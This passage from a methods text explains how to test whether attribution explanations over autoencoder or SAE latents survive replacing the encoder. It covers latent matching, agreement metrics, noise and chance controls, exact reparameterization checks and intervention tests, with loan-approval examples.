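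*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) gives a good example of such a rule. The paper would keep its title if the SAE method significantly outperformed a random substitute on at least 12 of 16 rows of results. If the random substitute scored within noise of the SAE method on at least 8, the paper would describe its contribution differently.

Keeping $f$ fixed includes keeping the output that the scores explain the same. Sarpong and Commey begin their procedure for investigating disagreement by checking that both explanations use the same output and features at the same level of detail. For example, a score of 2 on the log-odds scale and a score of 0.38 on the probability scale can describe the same change, from a probability of 0.50 to 0.88.

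The baseline should be an actual input, such as one applicant's file, because a latent vector of zeros may decode to a different file in each latent space. The tester should encode that input separately with each encoder.

### Replacements of comparable quality

If the new encoder reconstructs much worse than the old one, a change in scores may reflect only the poor reconstruction, as with the VAE that Cai and colleagues put into XPROA. So the tester should match the two encoders' reconstruction errors and vary one thing at a time, first the seed, then the training data, then the architecture.

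Benchmark scores are a less reliable basis for matching. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) split the variance of 34 metrics into differences between four SAE variants, differences between training seeds, and fluctuations within a training run. For two of the metrics at their standard settings, differences between the variants accounted for only 9% and 10% of the variance, so two SAEs with equal scores on such a metric may differ considerably in quality.

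Even a replacement that closely matches the original in quality may not preserve the explanation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Testing several replacements is better than testing one, but the pairwise comparisons are not independent. For example, five encoders give ten pairs, and each encoder appears in four of them.

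### Cases whose prediction changed

Two explanations are comparable only if they explain the same output. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, built this condition into a benchmark for altered photographs. They rotated, shifted, brightened or compressed each picture, or added noise. They then compared the attributions before and after only if the classifier's top class stayed the same. If the class changes, the attribution should usually change too, so counting that change as instability would penalise a method for responding correctly.

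After a 20-pixel shift, the filter kept only 0.1% of the pairs on average. The published retention rates conflict, however. One table gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet, while the highest rates for the five alterations in another table average only 41%. A stability score means little unless the reader also knows how many cases it covers.

Replacing an encoder leaves $f(x)$ the same but can change $f(G(E(x)))$, the model's output for the reconstruction, which is what latent scores explain. The filter should therefore keep a case only if $f$ predicts the same class for the original input and both reconstructions. Suppose a bank approves loans above 0.5, and its model returns 0.62 for a file, 0.60 for one reconstruction and 0.41 for the other. The filter should drop this file because one explanation would be for an approval and the other for a refusal.

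Checking only the class is too lenient here. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.51 both mean approval, but complete attributions for them would have to add up to very different totals. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention limiting the change in confidence as a stricter option. The tester could require the three outputs to lie within 0.05 of each other and apply the same limit to the decoded baselines.

The filter also tends to remove borderline cases, because a small reconstruction error can change their class. Applicants just below the threshold may be the most likely to ask for an explanation. The tester should report the share of cases retained for each encoder, because an encoder that preserves the decision for only 40% of applicants has already failed for the other 60%.

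The filter should not apply to the comparison cases that a sampler or LIME generates. Those cases are supposed to change the output, so discarding the ones that change the class would remove much of the evidence the scores are based on.

### Ways to match latents

Explanations that score words, pixels or form fields use the same features before and after a replacement, so they can be compared directly. To compare explanations that score latents, we first need a correspondence between the old latents and the new ones, and the methods for finding one differ in how much freedom they allow in the mapping.

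**One-to-one matching** pairs each old latent with one new latent, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) instead matched latents by their average activations on each of 50,000 photographs. The SAE training methods ranked in the same order on three measures of consistency under both kinds of matching. Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share a partner and found nearly the same set of matched latents as with strict pairing (an overlap of 0.978).

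Paulo and Belrose require a latent's encoder and decoder directions to select the same counterpart, which is a useful check for a single latent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that, under its assumptions, the probability that the two matchings agree approaches 1 as the training data grow. If the two matchings disagree, the latent may have no unique counterpart.

The result should also account for unmatched latents. If 40% of the latents have partners whose scores agree perfectly, the explanation may still have changed substantially, because the other 60% could have most of the attribution. The tester can report the share of total absolute attribution on matched latents.

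**Optimal transport** allows partial matches, so it can compare encoders with different numbers of latents. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes a version called soft matching, in which a table of non-negative weights connects $N$ old latents to $M$ new ones. Each row sums to $1/N$ and each column to $1/M$. When $N = M$, the best table reduces to a one-to-one matching.

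These fixed sums can force false matches. Suppose the old latents are income and savings, and the new ones are salary, rent received and savings. Old savings has a weight of $\tfrac12$, but new savings can take only $\tfrac13$. The remaining $\tfrac16$ has to go to salary or rent, although both are unrelated to savings.

**Rotation fitting**, or orthogonal Procrustes analysis, matches the spaces as a whole. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two encoders' latent vectors for the same cases. The method finds

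$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I}\lVert XR - Y\rVert_F = UV^{\top}, \qquad \text{where } U\Sigma V^{\top} = X^{\top}Y$$

is a singular value decomposition. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists three limitations: the spaces must have equal dimensions, the relationship must be linear, and the method needs paired examples. A replacement test supplies the pairs automatically, because both encoders process the same inputs. After fitting the rotation, the tester has to recompute the attributions in the rotated coordinates, since the old scores alone do not determine the new ones.

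**An unconstrained linear map** can also stretch and mix directions, and is the most flexible of the four.

### How alignment can create agreement

A flexible map can fit noise. If 50 latents from one encoder are used to predict a latent of another by least squares on 100 cases, the fit explains about half the variance on those cases even when all the values are random, but none on new cases. Shang, Tang and colleagues avoided this in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which compares 44 vision and language models. They fitted each rotation on one set of inputs and measured agreement on another. They also allowed no scaling, reasoning that high similarity would be unsurprising under a more permissive alignment.

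The tester should fit the alignment map to the latent vectors, without using the attribution scores. A map fitted to the scores could make them match whatever the latents represent. For example, the scores $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$ have the same length, so a quarter turn converts one into the other exactly.

Even a correct rotation can hide the failure the test is meant to find. The function $3z_1 + z_2$ had scores of $(3,1)$ in one set of whitened latents and $(4,0)$ in another, rotated by 45 degrees. Fitting a rotation recovers the angle, and after alignment both encoders give $(3,1)$. The two latent spaces contain the same information, but someone who uses only the second encoder will still get $(4,0)$. For scores attached to individual latents, the alignment should therefore only reorder latents and flip signs. A rotation is more useful for finding out why the one-to-one matching failed.

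### Three measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order of the features. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, and there are $n$ features and no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The top-$k$ Jaccard overlap, $J_k = |T\cap T'|/|T\cup T'|$, compares only the sets $T$ and $T'$ of the $k$ highest-scoring features in the two explanations. Some studies divide the number of shared features by $k$ instead. Two lists of three with one feature in common score $\tfrac13$ on that measure and $\tfrac15$ on Jaccard. Sign agreement is the share of features whose attributions have the same sign in both explanations.

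In this invented example, an explanation gives scores to ten features. The table compares it with explanations from three replacement encoders and ranks features by the absolute value of their scores.

| Change after the replacement | Rank correlation | Top-2 Jaccard | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top two trade places with the next two | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| The top two stay, and the other eight reverse their order | −0.02 | 1 | 1 |
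| Every score keeps its size but changes sign | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A bank that lists two reasons would reject the encoder in the first row despite its high rank correlation, and could accept the one in the second. With the encoder in the third row, the bank would tell applicants that their strengths were weaknesses. The original scores still matter, because when the top four are nearly equal, changes of 0.01 could swap the top two features with the next two.

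Real attributions show the same conflict. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report a rank agreement of 0.97 but a top-100 Jaccard overlap of 0.31, which corresponds to about 48 shared positions out of 100. They rescale the rank correlation $\rho$ to $(\rho+1)/2$, so the 0.97 corresponds to a correlation of 0.93, and the 0.60 they report for integrated gradients corresponds to a correlation of only 0.21.

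### Controls for noise and chance

Rerunning the method with the same encoder and new random draws measures the noise floor. The noise floor matters for LIME and sampled Shapley values, and is practically zero for integrated gradients. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that estimates of stability depended little on the number of reruns for LIME, SHAP and DiCE, a method that generates counterfactuals. On one dataset, however, using only five runs made the features look easier to tell apart than they were. Retraining the encoder with a new seed is a replacement, so it does not belong in this control.

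Chance agreement needs a separate estimate. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) estimates it for similarity between networks by shuffling which samples correspond. For attributions, the tester can compare one applicant's explanation from the old encoder with another applicant's explanation from the new one. If agreement is $s$ for the same applicant and $s_0$ for different applicants, then $(s-s_0)/(1-s_0)$ is the excess over chance as a share of the maximum possible excess. For example, if $s$ is 0.85 and $s_0$ is 0.80, the share is only 0.25. An explanation that is the same for every applicant has no excess, because $s$ equals $s_0$.

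An untrained encoder shows how much agreement comes from the method and architecture alone. One of Shang and colleagues' similarity measures was between 0.87 and 0.96 in all their comparisons, even those between networks with random weights, because the networks' average outputs differed by a constant offset. Their main measure was near zero for the random networks and much higher for trained ones.

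The untrained encoder should resemble the trained one in everything except what it has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* replaced a trained SAE encoder with a random one that had the same 131,072 latents. The average number of active latents was also similar, at about 123 and 128. But the distributions differed. The random encoder typically had only 50 active latents, and 11% of its latents were never active in the calibration sample. An untrained image autoencoder is less useful as a control, because its decoder returns noise and few cases would pass the prediction filter.

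### An exact rewrite with a known answer

The controls for noise and chance give estimates, but inserting an invertible matrix after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder gives a test with a known answer. Rescaling individual latents should not change any latent's integrated-gradients score, and applying any invertible matrix should not change the sum of the scores. If either check fails, the code has an error or the baseline was not transformed along with the latents.

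In Kim's procedure, the tester first confirms that the outputs are unchanged, and stops if they are not. The tester then compares the scores, then the decisions that depend on them, and finally repeats the comparison with any proposed remedy. Kim applied this to gradient scores for attention heads, which engineers use to decide which heads to remove from a network. In 66 checks, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after a rewrite was one in three. For one sentiment classifier, the two versions made identical predictions, but their rankings led to the removal of different heads, which left one version 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, about the level of guessing. Scores for input features do not change under such rewrites if the attribution rule satisfies implementation invariance.

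*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* shows why a rerun with a new seed cannot replace this control. The study examined a procedure for deciding whether a passage contains the evidence for an answer to a question. To count the directions in a language model's activations that carry real structure, the procedure shuffles each coordinate separately across the words of the passage and keeps the directions whose variance exceeds what remains after shuffling.

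The number of directions whose variance exceeds the shuffled reference depends on the axes. Suppose the data vary only along the first of two axes, with a variance of 4. Shuffling that coordinate leaves its variance at 4, so no direction exceeds the reference. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each coordinate has a variance of 2 and the two are perfectly correlated. Shuffling breaks the correlation and leaves a variance of about 2 in every direction. The original variance of 4 now exceeds the reference, so the count rises from zero to one.

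The experiment covered five language models, three sets of questions and five rotations per model. The rotations left the models' outputs on the verification prompts unchanged apart from tiny numerical errors, but they changed a median of 26% of the classifications, which the procedure makes by comparing a score with a fixed threshold. Rerunning the shuffles with a new seed and no rotation changed none of 1,200 matched decisions, so a test that varied only the seed would have missed this instability.

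The study added the seed control, a single rerun, after the main analysis. It covered 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, and in those combinations the rotations changed a median of 29% of the decisions. Some of the changes may also come from keeping the old threshold, because the rotations tended to lower the counts. The order of two matched passages, which doesn't depend on a threshold, reversed in a median of 10% of cases. Two alternative scores, built from inner products between activation vectors, changed by less than one ten-millionth and distinguished the passages about equally well.

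None of these measurements was an attribution, so we can't use 0.26 to estimate how often attributions would change. The same control would work for attributions if we calculate the correct answers from the transformation rules.

### Separating encoders from reruns

If a method is random, its scores vary between encoders and also between reruns with the same encoder. The following example is invented. Two encoders each produce two scores for income on the same application:

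| Encoder | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The averages lie 0.2 on either side of 0.5, so the variance between encoders is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Each run lies 0.1 from its encoder's average, so the variance within encoders is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The encoder's share is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} = \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.01} = 80\%.$$

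More reruns and averaging would reduce the other 20%, but would leave the encoder's part untouched.

This calculation treats the four runs as the whole population. If they are a sample, the variance is 0.08 between the encoders' averages and 0.02 between runs of the same encoder. Each average comes from only two noisy runs, so the 0.08 includes half of the 0.02. Subtracting that 0.01 leaves 0.07 for the encoders, or 78% of the total of 0.09 (0.07 + 0.02). With only two encoders, either figure is very uncertain.

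*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the same ratio, the intraclass correlation, to study scores for how well a description fits an SAE latent. A value of at least 0.75 counts as good in that study because "between" refers to real differences among latents, but a high value is bad in a replacement test. The tester should also report the standard deviations, 0.2 and 0.1 in the example, because the ratio would still be 80% if both variances were a million times smaller.

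An explanation that summarises many cases can also change with the choice of cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) therefore measures how much a discovered circuit changes when researchers resample the data and, separately, when they change the method's settings.

### Tests by intervention

Two explanations can agree and still be wrong about $f$, so the last step is to compare their predictions with measured outputs. The tester should edit the loan file directly, not through either decoder, as in the "prosperity" example, then run $f$ and check the result against the scores. For SAE latents, the equivalent is the ablation test. Li recommends reporting both how many matched pairs pass it and how many have a high decoder cosine.

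One common score for this step is infidelity, the expected squared gap between the predicted and the measured fall in the output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $I$ is the amount removed from each feature, and lower values are better. The result depends on what the tester removes. For $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and gradient × input gives $(1,1)$. Removing either feature alone lowers the output by 1. Gradient × input predicts this drop, but integrated gradients predicts $\tfrac12$. Removing both features also lowers the output by 1. Integrated gradients predicts this drop, but gradient × input predicts 2.

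*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls two criteria non-equivalent if they favor opposite explanations of the same output, and gives examples among established criteria. Calling two explanations "equally faithful" is therefore meaningful only for a stated criterion and set of edits.

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) found explanations that differed even though they were equally faithful by one criterion. The models were neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers under limits on vehicle capacity, delivery times and distance. Afifi used gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLift to explain each choice of the next stop. To measure faithfulness, he altered the data of the customer with the highest attribution score and recorded how often the choice changed. With gradients, it changed about half the time. Averaged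 over six versions of the network, the rates for the three methods differed by no more than 0.02.

The methods produced different results for which kind of constraint mattered most. For the networks with a standard attention encoder, gradients assigned about 60% of the attribution to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients assigned the largest share, over 40%, to delivery times. A dispatcher using the gradient explanation would look for a larger van, but one using integrated gradients would look for a later delivery slot.

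The faithfulness test could not settle this because it changed customers' entire records and never compared the constraints. A record includes both demand and delivery times, so two methods can pick the same customer for different reasons. A test to decide between them would have to change only the demand, then only the delivery times, and measure each effect.

Afifi also compared explanations from networks trained with different seeds. For one version, the main type of constraint matched in 98.5% of comparisons, but the top customer matched in only 50.4%. This was not a replacement in the sense used here, because the whole network changed with the seed, but it shows how much the result can depend on whether the tester compares broad categories or individual features. The 98.5% also needs to be compared with the shuffled control, because agreement would be high even between unrelated decisions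 if one category dominated nearly all of them.

### What passing and failing allow one to claim

A failure at one step has different consequences from a failure at another:

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Shuffled cases agree as well as matched ones | The explanations hardly depend on the case, so their agreement is no evidence of validity |
| Reruns disagree as much as different encoders do | The method is too noisy to show an effect of the encoder; average more reruns and repeat the test |
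| An exact rewrite changes the scores | The scores depend on the choice of coordinates, and no retraining is needed to show it |
| Exact rewrites pass, but retrained encoders disagree beyond the noise floor | The encoders differ in more than the tested coordinates; any claim has to name the encoder |
| Retrained encoders agree, but the edits contradict them | The encoders share an error, or the attribution rule does not suit the claim |
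| Retrained encoders agree, and the edits confirm them | The claim holds for this model, these kinds of cases and edits, and this kind of replacement |

Passing the test with new seeds is not evidence that an explanation would survive an encoder with a different architecture or training set. Even if none of 300 independent explanations changed, the true rate of change could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A stable explanation can also be wrong, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress.

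A failed test does not prove either explanation false. *PhysSAE* describes the poorly matching SAEs it found as different but equally valid decompositions of the same latent space. Each set of scores may still correctly predict the effect of editing the latents it scores.

The bank could make a weaker claim instead of naming the encoder in every letter. It could report the total for a group of latents, or leave two features unranked when their order differs between encoders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, for retrained models with strongly correlated features, no method can rank all the features, give the same ranking every time and remain faithful to each model. The theorem does not apply directly when only the encoder changes, because there is then a single $f$ to be faithful to. But a partial ranking avoids asserting an order that the next encoder would reverse.
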